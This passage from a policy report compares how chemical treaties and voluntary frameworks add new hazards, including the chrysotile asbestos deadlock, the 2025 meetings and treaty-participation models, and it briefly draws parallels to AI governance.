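Eighteen states, including Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, India, Russia and South Korea, have a stronger protection. They declared that no new listing would bind them until they ratified it, so they can avoid a duty by doing nothing. China ratified the 2009 listings in 2013. India accepted five of the nine in December 2020.

A Stockholm listing may therefore bind far fewer countries at first than agreed to it. However, a state that stays out still faces limits on trading the chemical with countries that are bound. Bound countries can import it only for permitted uses or safe disposal. If they export it to a state that is not bound, that state must certify each year how it will use the chemical and limit releases.

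### Listing under the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention's procedure usually starts when two countries in different regions of the world ban or severely restrict a chemical for health or environmental reasons. If their notices contain the required information, an expert committee reviews the case. It can then recommend the chemical for listing and draft a guidance document for importing countries. A developing country can also propose for listing a pesticide formulation that causes severe harm under the conditions in which its farmers use it.

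Once the parties list a chemical, each government states whether it will accept imports, and exporting countries must make sure their companies comply with its decision. The treaty made this consent procedure binding, after countries had followed it voluntarily since 1989. A listing takes effect for every party, and none can opt out. Perhaps for that reason, the parties can add a chemical only by consensus, so a single government can block a listing.

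Many governments see a listing as a ban or the first step towards one, not just as an exchange of information (Chasek, 2023, *The Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure*). In 2022, opponents of listing the weedkiller acetochlor argued that a listing would raise farmers' costs and threaten the supply of cheap food.

These fears have some basis. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats pesticides on the Rotterdam list as highly hazardous, and Argentina says that private certification schemes refuse produce grown with them. A farmer could therefore lose a foreign customer even though the treaty still allows the pesticide. Observers at the 2025 meeting replied that major certifiers had classed the disputed pesticides as hazardous before any Rotterdam listing. If so, listing them would add little to farmers' difficulties.

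The commercial effects could make the Rotterdam Convention's duties heavier in practice than on paper. But they do not explain why the Stockholm Convention adds substances more readily, because a Stockholm listing warns buyers too, and it also imposes legal controls.

### Chrysotile asbestos from 2004 to 2025

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, strengthens cement pipes and roofing sheets. Its fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The Rotterdam Convention covers every other form of asbestos, but for more than 20 years its parties have been unable to agree on adding chrysotile.

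An expert committee first recommended listing chrysotile in early 2004, and governments failed to agree on it at a preparatory meeting that September. They failed again in 2006, when the recommendation came before the full Conference of the Parties. *Chrysotile on Ice* (Renner, 2007) correctly calls this the second failure, though some accounts date the dispute from 2006.

The objectors have changed over time:

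| Year | States that opposed listing |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Zimbabwe |

Their arguments have changed less. In 2006, some objectors said the science was uncertain, while others said the material was too useful. The Chrysotile Institute, which the Canadian government funded, argued that chrysotile was less toxic than other types of asbestos and that builders could use it safely. Critics answered that controlled use was unrealistic in developing countries. The World Health Organization classifies chrysotile as a human carcinogen and supports listing it.

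The scientific objection is hard to reconcile with the parties' own record. In 2006, they agreed that chrysotile met the criteria for listing but failed to list it. In 2025, the six objectors disputed that it met the criteria, citing a lack of evidence of harm and the material's economic importance, which the criteria do not include.

Trade explains the pattern better. Russia and Kazakhstan produced as much as 70 percent of the world's asbestos, according to Chemistry World's report on the 2017 meeting, *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*. Canada's government announced in 2012 that it would no longer oppose the listing, a year after the country's last asbestos mines stopped production, though the medical evidence had not changed much. This did not affect the outcome, because listing requires consensus and other countries still objected.

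### The 2025 meeting

In Geneva in April and May 2025, Rotterdam's parties considered ten recommended entries and listed two:

| Entry | Use | Result | Opponents named in the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbosulfan | Insecticide | Listed | None |
| Fenthion, concentrated formulations for ultra-low-volume spraying | Pesticide | Listed | None |
| Acetochlor | Weedkiller | Postponed | Several, not named |
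| Chlorpyrifos | Insecticide | Postponed | Russia, India |
| Chrysotile asbestos | Building material | Postponed | Six states, as above |
| Iprodione | Fungicide | Postponed | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Iran |
| Mercury | Industrial processes | Postponed | Argentina, Kyrgyzstan, Russia |
| Methyl bromide | Fumigant | Postponed | Russia, Iran; India had reservations |
| Paraquat | Weedkiller | Postponed | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay, Venezuela |
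| Paraquat dichloride formulations | Weedkiller | Postponed | The same five and Guyana |

The two successes surprised many delegates because countries that used these pesticides had blocked their addition for about a decade. Down To Earth (2025), an Indian environmental magazine, reported speculation that nobody still produced or used fenthion. Another possibility was that training and technical help had made governments more confident about the alternatives. IISD noted that producing countries caused almost all the remaining deadlocks.

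Some of the eight failures leave larger gaps than others. The Montreal Protocol already controls methyl bromide, the Minamata Convention controls mercury, and the Stockholm Convention now covers chlorpyrifos. Some delegates argued that a Rotterdam listing would duplicate or complicate those controls. No comparable global treaty controls chrysotile or paraquat, so importing countries lose more when the parties to the Rotterdam Convention fail to list them.

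The closest comparison between the two treaties is how they handled chlorpyrifos, which can damage children's developing brains. On May 4, Stockholm's parties agreed to eliminate it, with 22 exemptions by Down To Earth's count. The next day, Russia and India opposed a Rotterdam listing that would have required only consent to imports. India made about 24,000 tonnes of chlorpyrifos in 2021 and exported half of it. On May 8, Rotterdam's parties postponed the decision to 2027.

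### Attempts to allow voting

Rotterdam's parties have repeatedly tried to get around the consensus rule. In 2017, twelve African countries proposed letting a three-quarters majority list a chemical. A small group of objectors would then have almost no power to block a listing. Six votes against would be enough only if fewer than 18 of the Convention's 167 parties voted in favor.

The rule is difficult to change because it is part of the treaty. Parties can adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote, but it takes effect only after three-quarters of them have ratified it, and only for those that have. A government that wanted to keep its veto could refuse to ratify.

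In 2023, supporters of reform tried to bypass the objectors by proposing a new annex for chemicals that had failed to win consensus. The consent procedure would apply only among countries that ratified the annex. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed, so slightly more than a quarter of those voting must have opposed it, many more than usually object to any one chemical. Some governments may want to keep a veto for future chemicals that matter to them, even if they don't object to the current ones.

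At the 2025 meeting, the parties postponed a decision on the voting provisions in their rules of procedure, which they have never agreed on. Kazakhstan proposed letting the parties drop an item from the agenda after three unsuccessful meetings, but later withdrew the proposal. The change would have helped opponents of listing chrysotile. Brazil wanted a permanent committee on the Convention's effectiveness, partly because it considers the expert committee's recommendations poorly founded. Most parties rejected Brazil's proposal and agreed instead to more training and information-gathering.

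### Adjustments and amendments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has different rules for tightening existing controls and for adding new substances. An "adjustment" changes the timetable for a chemical the Protocol already covers. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification.

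An "amendment" can add new chemicals, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties have used both methods:

- **1990.** An adjustment replaced partial cuts in the original chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) with a complete phase-out, due in developed countries by 2000. An amendment added ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform.
- **1992.** An amendment added methyl bromide and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had served as less harmful substitutes for CFCs.
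- **2007.** An adjustment brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs by ten years, to 2020 in developed countries and 2030 in developing ones.
- **2016.** The Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate.

IISD's *Can Global Chemicals Governance Help Phaseouts in Other Sectors?* (2022) says this ability to evolve helped the Protocol succeed. A state that joins accepts some uncertainty about how strictly the Protocol will control the listed chemicals, but it does not have to accept duties on chemicals that nobody has yet discussed.

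Countries can take years to ratify an amendment. The Kigali Amendment took effect in January 2019, but China and India did not ratify it until 2021, and the United States did not until 2022. Every party eventually ratified the four earlier amendments, partly because of restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out.

The treaties differ in how they adopt a decision and in whom it binds:

| Decision | Votes needed | Who is bound |
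|---|---|---|
| Stockholm listing | Consensus, or three-quarters as a last resort | Every party that does not refuse within a year; the 18 states with declarations only if they ratify |
| Rotterdam listing | Consensus | Every party |
| Montreal adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds including majorities of developing and developed countries | Every party |
| Montreal amendment | Consensus, or two-thirds | Only parties that ratify |

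A government that loses a vote on a Stockholm Convention listing or a Montreal Protocol amendment can decline to be bound without stopping the others from going ahead. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a government can avoid a listing only by blocking it for everyone. Only a Montreal Protocol adjustment can bind a government against its will, and it applies to chemicals that the government has already agreed to control.

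### Why the stricter treaty lists more readily

Rotterdam's consensus rule is the most direct explanation for its failures to add substances. Most of the blocked substances had many supporters and only a few named opponents, so a three-quarters vote would probably have added them. This is less certain for methyl bromide, because many parties opposed listing it when the 2025 discussion began.

Parties to the Stockholm Convention rarely need to vote on listing a substance, but in 2015 they voted to list pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, over India's objection. Because a vote is possible, a government with few allies will probably lose if it simply refuses, so it does better to ask for an exemption. Under the Rotterdam Convention, the same government can refuse and wait, because the other parties can't list a substance by outvoting it.

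The right to stay out makes majority voting easier to accept. Under the Stockholm Convention, India had to ratify the pentachlorophenol listing before being bound by it, and the United Nations records no such ratification, although India has accepted another chemical listed that year. Russia and India, the two countries named as opposing the listing of chlorpyrifos under the Rotterdam Convention, both have this right under Stockholm. They could let the Stockholm decision to eliminate chlorpyrifos pass and decide later whether to apply it at home, whereas a Rotterdam listing would have bound them without further consent.

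But a country that stays out of a Stockholm listing can still lose export sales, because countries bound by the listing can buy the chemical only for permitted uses. Exemptions therefore matter to exporters as well as users. The chlorpyrifos exemptions cover particular combinations of crops and pests, as well as locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks and termites in building foundations. India can continue to sell to countries with those exemptions, at least for a few years.

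Exemptions seem to matter most for chemicals in wide use. In 2025, Stockholm's parties listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which make plastics flexible and have many other uses, with a long series of exemptions, some lasting until 2041. But the parties listed PFHxS, a relative of PFOA, without any exemptions in 2022, so exemptions cannot be the whole reason for Stockholm's success.

Commercial interests better explain which governments object to a listing than why the two treaties differ. Canada stopped defending asbestos after its mines closed, and Rotterdam listed fenthion when demand may already have disappeared. But powerful industries also depended on the chemicals that Stockholm listed in 2025. Commercial interests affected both treaties, but only Rotterdam let a single government veto a listing to protect its own.

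Funding and weak enforcement may also have made Stockholm's demanding obligations easier to accept. The Global Environment Facility allocated $413 million from its latest funding round to help countries carry out the Stockholm Convention, while Rotterdam has no comparable funding arrangement. Stockholm also had no compliance procedure until 2023, and its parties elected the first members of the compliance committee in 2025. For most of the treaty's history, governments could agree to a demanding listing with little fear of a formal review if they failed to comply.

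Two treaties are too few to measure how much each factor contributes, particularly because Stockholm has majority voting, exemptions and opt-outs while Rotterdam has none of them. The chlorpyrifos case at least rules out differences between the chemicals as the main reason, since both meetings considered it in the same week. The most plausible explanation is that Stockholm combines majority voting with a right for each state to stay out. Majority voting prevents a few governments from deciding for everyone, and the right to stay out makes losing a vote tolerable. Binding force may still make governments cautious, but the weight of the duty seems to matter less than whether they can limit or postpone it.

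### UV-328 and the cost of exemptions

Parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed in 2023 to eliminate UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight. The airline industry had told the convention's expert committee that it was already moving to alternatives for sealing tapes and adhesives. That was wrong, and UV-328 later turned up in nearly 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries, at 8 or 9 grams per aircraft.

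Countries waiting for these aircraft would have broken the treaty by importing them. Between December 2024 and February 2025, just before the deadline, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Thailand, the European Union, Norway and Ethiopia refused the UV-328 listing. Ethiopia then proposed a new exemption. In May 2025, the parties reopened the listing and allowed certain aircraft uses until the end of 2030. This was the first time they had amended an existing entry at a party's request, and they did not consult the expert committee.

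The amount of UV-328 involved was tiny, but delegates worried about the precedent. A company that expects an exemption later has less reason to give the committee accurate information during the review, and it could gain an advantage over competitors that had already paid for a substitute. The same problem arose on a larger scale with chlorpyrifos and medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, when governments asked the conference for exemptions that the committee had not considered necessary. One delegate complained that these requests "bypassed rigorous review".

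To limit the damage, the parties described the situation as extraordinary, strongly urged governments not to add exemptions this way again, and required annual reports from countries that use the new one. The appeal not to repeat the procedure is not binding, so a future majority could ignore it.

Reopening the listing may still have been better than leaving it unchanged. A party that refuses a listing can continue every use of the chemical, whereas the new exemption covers only certain aircraft parts and ends on a fixed date. The exemption will have increased the treaty's control over UV-328 if the six parties now accept the listing, but if they stay out, the treaty's members will have weakened their review process for little gain.

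## How a voluntary chemicals framework takes up emerging issues

The chemical treaties cover only a small share of the hazardous substances in use. In *Investigation of elements in support of the global post 2020 framework*, Tuncak, Goldenman and colleagues (2018) counted 31 chemicals under the Stockholm Convention and 50 under the Rotterdam Convention, while companies had registered more than 21,000 substances with the European Chemicals Agency. Not all of those are dangerous, but nearly two-thirds of the chemicals that EU countries produced in 2015, by weight, were hazardous to health.

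In 2006, governments created a voluntary framework for chemical dangers that the treaties leave out. Its record helps test the claim that binding treaties make their parties reluctant to recognise new problems. If the claim is right, governments should recognise a problem more quickly when doing so doesn't commit them to act.

### Who takes part and who decides

At a 2002 summit in Johannesburg, governments set a goal that by 2020 the world would produce and use chemicals in ways that minimise significant harm to health and the environment. In 2006, the first International Conference on Chemicals Management adopted the Strategic Approach to International Chemicals Management (SAICM) to help reach that goal. Its documents list 46 objectives and 273 suggested activities but do not rank the activities by priority. No government or company is legally required to carry out any of them.

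Companies and campaigners usually attend treaty meetings as observers, but in SAICM they are full participants. Governments, UN agencies, chemical manufacturers, trade unions, health organisations and environmental groups can each nominate an "emerging policy issue". The secretariat reviews the nominations and prepares them for the conference, which decides which ones to take up, normally by consensus.

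The criteria include the size of the problem, the harm it does, how many sectors it affects and how much people already know about it, according to SAICM Knowledge's *Creating a Strong Policy Framework for Sound Chemicals Management*. The conference also considers what other bodies are doing, to avoid duplicating their work. Between 2009 and 2015, it took up eight issues:

| Issue | Year | The concern |
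|---|---|---|
| Chemicals in products | 2009 | Labels often omit hazardous ingredients |
| Lead in paint | 2009 | Lead damages children's nervous systems |
| Nanotechnology and manufactured nanomaterials | 2009 | Familiar substances may pose new risks as tiny particles |
| Hazardous substances in electrical and electronic products | 2009 | Informal recycling exposes women and children to them |
| Perfluorinated chemicals | 2009, with a further resolution in 2012 | They persist in the environment and may harm the immune system |
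| Endocrine-disrupting chemicals | 2012 | They interfere with hormones |
| Environmentally persistent pharmaceutical pollutants | 2015 | Medicines harm wildlife and contribute to drug-resistant infections |
| Highly hazardous pesticides | 2015 | They cause severe or irreversible harm |

The dates come from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–29 September 2023* (2023). InforMEA, a UN database of environmental agreements, lists the 2012 resolution on perfluorinated chemicals. Six of the eight issues are formally called "emerging policy issues". The other two, highly hazardous pesticides and perfluorinated chemicals, are called "issues of concern".

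Most of these dangers were old. Doctors had known for generations that lead poisons children, and farmers had used dangerous pesticides for decades. An old problem can qualify as "emerging" if governments have done too little about it, so the list is weaker evidence of how fast participants recognise new dangers than the word suggests.

SAICM's participants can, however, take up broader problems than the treaties allow. In May 2009, the Stockholm Convention's parties listed one perfluorinated chemical, PFOS, and its close relatives. The same month, SAICM's conference asked international organisations to consider ways to reduce emissions of perfluorinated chemicals in general. The conference could also take up nanotechnology and poor product labelling, which a treaty could not list because they are not chemicals.

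The conference added five issues in 2009, one in 2012 and two in 2015. It added none at its next meeting, which the pandemic delayed by three years to 2023, even though in 2019 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had identified eleven other issues that posed risks, including arsenic, cadmium, microplastics and bisphenol A. Over the same period, the Stockholm Convention's parties continued to add chemicals. An issue can cover thousands of chemicals, so the two lists are not directly comparable, but they give little support to the idea that a voluntary body keeps its list more up to date.

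### Lead in paint

The clearest progress has been on lead in paint. In 2009, the Global Alliance to Eliminate Lead Paint, an international partnership, set out to persuade every country to restrict the production, import, sale and use of lead paint by law. According to SAICM Knowledge, 43 percent of countries, or about 84 of the world's 195, had such laws by December 2021. The Global Environment Facility was helping 40 countries introduce laws and working with some manufacturers to phase out lead.

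These figures overstate SAICM's effect because some countries had acted long before. The United States, for example, banned lead in household paint in 1978. UNEP's 2020 report *An Assessment on Issues of Concern* found that some countries with lead paint laws still needed effective monitoring and enforcement. Twelve years after the conference took up the issue, more than half of all countries had no such law.

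Lead in paint was also an unusually easy problem. Scientists agreed on the harm, manufacturers already sold paint without added lead, and one government could largely copy another's law. Few of the other seven issues have all these advantages.

At the 2023 conference, the African governments attributed SAICM's successes mainly to its voluntary structure and holistic approach, citing the lead paint partnership as an example. The voluntary structure may well have helped governments, companies and health groups agree on a common aim, but that aim was to pass binding national laws. The case therefore mainly shows that a voluntary scheme can lead to binding rules. It provides little evidence about whether voluntary promises by paint manufacturers would have been enough.

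### Endocrine disruptors

The conference took up endocrine disruptors in 2012. Eight years later, UNEP's assessment put the number of suspected endocrine disruptors at more than 1,400, in products ranging from pesticides to cosmetics. Regulators had screened only a small number of them.

UNEP suggested adding endocrine disruptors to the Globally Harmonized System, an international standard for warning labels and safety data sheets. Countries choose whether to put this standard into their own law. According to Tuncak and colleagues, governments decided to develop it in 1992 and published the first version in 2003, but only 67 countries had implemented it by 2018. Most of these were industrialised countries that export chemicals and benefit from common labels. Many poorer countries, which mainly import chemicals, had not adopted it.

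Scientific knowledge of endocrine disruptors has advanced further than regulation. In November 2026, UNEP and the World Health Organization released their first major update of the evidence since 2012, according to allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026). Arete News' *Global chemicals pact advances as persistent pollution concerns grow* (2026) notes that the update found stronger links between these chemicals and a range of health problems.

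SAICM's voluntary status may not be the main reason for the slow progress on endocrine disruptors. Governments can ban lead in paint with one short rule, but over a thousand chemicals with many uses are suspected endocrine disruptors, and regulators must first establish which ones are harmful. Parties to a binding treaty would have had to do the same scientific work.

### Identifying a problem without acting on it

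Tuncak and colleagues criticised SAICM for having no mechanism to take a concern further once it has been identified as an emerging issue. The wording of the conference's resolutions supports this criticism. According to SAICM's website, the conference uses them to recognise the need to address a problem, agree on the necessary actions, and ask particular participants to "consider" taking some of them. The procedure has no further step if a participant decides against an action.

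The first of their two further criticisms was that SAICM had no provisions for monitoring and evaluating what governments did. This is slightly too strong, since the secretariat compiled progress reports and an independent evaluation covered 2006 to 2015. However, the final evaluation did not reach the full conference until 2023, eight years after the period it covered, when delegates were already finishing SAICM's replacement.

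The other criticism was that SAICM lacked money, largely because governments had no clear obligations. The Stockholm Convention, which imposes obligations, has substantial funding from the Global Environment Facility. Clear obligations may attract funding, or governments may accept them only on problems they are already willing to pay for.

Four Nordic environmental groups commissioned this analysis, which began from the conclusion that the voluntary approach had been insufficient. Tuncak and colleagues proposed legal duties to run national safety systems, disclose hazardous ingredients and phase out chemicals of global concern. But they wanted discussion of emerging issues to remain voluntary, because they thought SAICM was good at raising awareness of them. On this view, governments should be free to discuss a danger before anyone has to act on it, provided that a separate, binding procedure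 exists for the next step.

### The Global Framework on Chemicals

Boursorama's *Genève accueille la première conférence dédiée au cadre mondial sur la gestion* reports that 110 countries adopted SAICM's successor, the Global Framework on Chemicals, by consensus in Bonn in September 2023. The framework is also voluntary and open to companies and civil society. It has 28 targets, most of them for 2030.

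Participants still nominate issues, the secretariat reviews and publishes the nominations, and the conference decides. To qualify, an issue must be potentially harmful and likely to benefit from international action. It must also meet at least one of three conditions: few people recognise it yet, governments have not done enough about it, or current science suggests a potential concern. If there are several nominations, the conference can prioritise the issues that matter most and on which progress is most likely.

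The main change comes after the conference adopts an issue. The conference decides whether to set up a working group or give the task to an existing organisation, and identifies actions and dates where possible. The work then follows a plan with deadlines, targets and indicators, so outsiders can judge the results. Making someone responsible for the next step partly answers the criticism of SAICM. However, the process has no route to binding controls, and participants face no penalty for missing a deadline.

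The new procedure could also be slow. The conference normally meets every three years, so an issue that misses one meeting may wait until the next. During the negotiations, some delegates wanted a quicker way to revise the framework's annexes, which include the procedure for new issues. China and Russia wanted the whole text to be revised the same way, and the conference dropped the proposal for quicker revisions.

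Delegates also disagreed over whether to transfer the eight existing issues automatically, so the conference kept them only provisionally until its next meeting.

Funding was harder to agree on. African governments proposed a coordinated fee on basic chemicals to pay for safety work, but China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States were among the opponents. Norway and others suggested indicating how much each country might contribute to the secretariat, with no consequences for not paying. Japan, the United States and several others rejected that too, because they wanted contributions to be entirely voluntary. Evidently, governments can resist a precise expectation even when it isn't legally binding.

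### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The framework's first conference took place in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026. According to allAfrica, which drew on a UNEP statement, participants made several decisions:

- They adopted a first set of indicators, covering some of the targets, and asked the secretariat to develop an online reporting tool.
- They started two programmes, one to strengthen national laws and institutions, and one to involve businesses in construction, electronics, healthcare and textiles.
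- They extended the framework's fund, which can now accept voluntary contributions until the end of 2033 and make payments until the end of 2035.
- They agreed to continue work on several existing issues, including endocrine disruptors, highly hazardous pesticides, lead in paint, perfluorinated chemicals, electronics and nanomaterials.

Possible new concerns were on the agenda, but the reported decisions include no new issue. If participants adopt a ninth issue at the next conference, in Malta in 2029, it will be the first since 2015.

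The main dispute was over pesticides. The 2023 framework calls for effective measures by 2035 to phase out highly hazardous pesticides in agriculture, but only where users have not managed the risks and where safer, affordable alternatives exist. In *Commitments In New Chemicals Framework Should Catalyze Strong Global Action On Pesticides*, Pesticide Action Network welcomed the target but regretted its lack of urgency. The group had wanted the most dangerous pesticides out of agriculture by 2030.

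Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *Delegates Clash Over Hazardous Pesticide Metrics At UN Chemicals Summit* that African countries and health advocates wanted to measure the phase-out of hazardous pesticides strictly, while manufacturers preferred voluntary pledges. The African proposal would have recorded each country's bans and import restrictions and checked whether the pesticides had gone out of use, according to UA.News' *UN Geneva summit has yet to agree pesticide phase-out indicators*. Argentina, Brazil and Chile warned that strict international rules could become hidden trade barriers. Saudi Arabia wanted to protect commercial secrets, and Algeria, Iran and Syria objected to the administrative burden. CropLife International, which represents pesticide companies such as Bayer and Syngenta, argued for relying on existing voluntary monitoring. The European Union and Switzerland supported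 better monitoring but suggested leaving the disputed indicators to a working group.

Governments raise much the same objections to listings under the Rotterdam Convention, even though the indicators would not have been binding. Governments had agreed in 2015 that highly hazardous pesticides were a problem, perhaps because such a broad category did not single out any country's exports. Opposition grew when others proposed to measure what each country was doing. This suggests that governments object to a measure's expected commercial cost as well as its legal force.

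Progress on pesticides has also been slow in other ways. Delegates announced a Global Alliance on Highly Hazardous Pesticides at the 2023 conference. Accounts of its current status conflict, but according to *OSN*, the Slovak news agency TASR's version of an AFP report, participants won't start preparing to create it until the 2029 meeting. That would be 14 years after SAICM's conference took up the issue.

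### Prior informed consent before and after it became binding

SAICM and the treaties deal with different problems, which limits what a comparison can show. The closest thing to a before-and-after test is the procedure that lets countries refuse imports of hazardous chemicals. Two UN agencies, UNEP and the Food and Agriculture Organization, started it in 1989 as a voluntary scheme under which exporting countries were supposed to respect each importer's decision.

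Governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in 1998 to make the procedure binding, but it did not enter into force until 2004. In the meantime, they voluntarily followed the Convention's new rules for selecting chemicals. The list grew much more slowly after 2004:

| Period | Legal status | Chemicals on the list | Average net growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–1998 | Voluntary | From 0 to 27 | 3.0 a year |
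| 1998–2004 | Voluntary, under the Convention's selection rules | From 27 to 41 | 2.3 a year |
| 2004–2018 | Binding | From 41 to 50 | 0.6 a year |

The last row slightly understates the number of new decisions because some broader entries replaced narrower ones. The pace was still low at the meetings from 2022 to 2025.

The list would probably have grown more slowly after 2004 even if the procedure had stayed voluntary, mainly because the remaining cases were harder. The early list included pesticides such as DDT, which the United States had banned for most uses in 1972, and few countries had much to lose by adding it. The remaining candidates were more likely to be chemicals that farmers and manufacturers still used. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that binding force discourages the recognition of new dangers.

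The rules for choosing chemicals changed as well. In the original scheme, one country's ban was generally enough to put a chemical forward, whereas the Convention requires action by two countries in different regions. The UN agencies ran the original scheme with expert advice and did not need a conference of governments to approve each chemical, but under the Convention one government can block a listing.

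Tuncak and colleagues note that when governments negotiated the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, most chemical production was in Western Europe, the United States and Japan. China, India, Brazil and South Africa have since become major producers and exporters. More governments therefore have an industry to protect, including some that once had little reason to oppose listing a chemical.

The years from 1998 to 2004 are the most informative because governments knew that the list would soon become binding and still added 14 chemicals. Four of the 14 were forms of asbestos that industry had largely abandoned. Efforts to list chrysotile, the form still in wide use, failed in 2004 and have failed ever since. The same legal duties would have applied to all five forms, so the difference between chrysotile and the other four was commercial.

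Binding force may still have contributed to the slowdown, because a government that could ignore a voluntary listing had less reason to fight one, even when it covered a valuable export. But this history doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from binding force and how much from harder cases and the national veto. The Stockholm Convention's record suggests that the veto matters a great deal.

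### From states to AI developers

The main obstacle to applying these findings to AI is that treaties depend on the consent of those they bind. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and many treaties also let members refuse later additions, so negotiators have to win governments over with exemptions, funding or delays. A domestic law binds a company whether or not it agrees. California's legislators did not need OpenAI's consent to include loss of control in their definition of catastrophic risk, and no developer could block them as Russia has blocked the listing of chrysotile under the Rotterdam Convention. That deadlock is therefore weak evidence that binding AI laws would prevent new dangers from being recognized.

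Companies can still resist by lobbying legislators or keeping a product out of a market. They also regain some control when the law lets them write their own rules, as California's does. A developer can then leave dangers outside the statutory definition off its own list, much as any government can block the listing of a chemical under the Rotterdam Convention. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories less control because it also requires them to assess harmful manipulation.

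The Strategic Approach to International Chemicals Management (SAICM) is a closer match for the voluntary AI pledges, but it is more open, because a trade union or a health charity can nominate an issue for its conference. Under the White House accord of September 2026, the companies that signed are to develop common standards among themselves, and outsiders have no equivalent right to put a danger on their agenda.

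The AI field also changes faster than the chemicals field. A chemical's basic properties do not change, so evidence gathered during a ten-year review is still useful at the end. OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings rose from High to Critical in about seven months, much less than the three years between meetings of the chemicals conference. Independent laboratories can also buy and test most chemicals, but outside evaluators of an unreleased AI model depend on its developer for access.

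The dispute over pesticide indicators probably has a closer parallel in AI, because it concerned the consequences of being measured rather than a state's right to refuse. A developer gives up little by adding a danger to its framework if no test or threshold comes with it, as OpenAI did with its research topics. It is more likely to resist when someone proposes a measurement that could show it doing badly. The Global Framework tries to overcome this resistance without legal force by requiring deadlines and indicators for each new issue, but its participants have not yet tried this on a newly adopted issue.

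## Whether binding rules deter participation

Treaty negotiators worry that if they demand too much, the states they most need will refuse to join or will later leave. Legislators face a milder version of this problem with AI developers, which can opt out of the voluntary parts of a law and can withhold a product from the market or threaten to do so.

### The trade-off between depth and membership

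Suppose ten states are negotiating a cut in pollution. The least willing would accept a cut of at most 1 unit, the next at most 2 units, and so on up to 10. If every member has to make the same cut, the treaty's total effect is the number of members multiplied by its depth:

| Cut required of each member | States that join | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |
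| 10 | 1 | 10 |

The weakest treaty and the strictest treaty produce the same small total cut. Inducements such as money or trade benefits can increase it. If they made every state willing to cut 3 more units, a treaty requiring 7 units would attract seven members and cut 49 units in total.

High compliance can hide this trade-off. In the early 1990s, legal scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes observed that states usually comply with treaties even without enforcement. They blamed most breaches on unclear wording, lack of capacity or economic upheaval, and recommended technical help over punishment. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states choose which treaties to make, and mostly choose ones that require little change. They compared this with a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still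 makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

In one model, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent. Each gains if both cut their tariffs, but gains more in the short run by cheating. The other state can punish cheating by raising its own tariffs again. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but more generally, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get larger, so deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

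By the same reasoning, if every large developer complied with California's SB 53, this would not show that developers would comply with a stricter law.

Punishing members for cheating does nothing about states that never join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how large a treaty can grow if every state is free to leave. A simple version of his model has ten identical states. Each unit of pollution cut by any state is worth 1 to every state, and cutting q units costs a state q²/2. A state acting alone cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gains. Treaty members instead each cut the amount that is best for the group, which is 2 units with two members, 3 with three, and so on. If a member leaves, the others reduce their cuts to suit the smaller group.

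| Members | Net benefit to a member that stays | Net benefit to it if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

When all ten states join the treaty, each cuts 10 units at a cost of 50 and receives a benefit of 100. A state that leaves cuts only 1 unit, at a cost of 0.5, and still benefits from the 81 units the other nine cut. Any treaty with more than three members therefore loses states until three remain. The ten states together then cut 16 units, compared with 10 without a treaty and 100 with full cooperation. Barrett found that larger treaties can be stable in other versions of the model, but mainly where cooperation adds little to what states would do alone.

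In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett showed that states can sometimes achieve more by asking less of each other. If all ten states in the example agreed to cut 2 units each, they would cut 20 in total. A state would gain only 0.5 by leaving if the others carried on, so even slight embarrassment might keep it in. If the treaty required 5 units each, a state would gain 8 by leaving, and the treaty would need a real penalty to keep it in.

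### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. Months before governments agreed the text, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries from such limits or seriously harmed the American economy. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

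Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they rose well above the 1990 level. In December 2011, the government announced that it would withdraw, saying it would have to spend about 14 billion Canadian dollars on other countries' emission credits to comply. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next commitment period. Canada avoided both buying the credits and making up the shortfall by leaving just before the first period ended.

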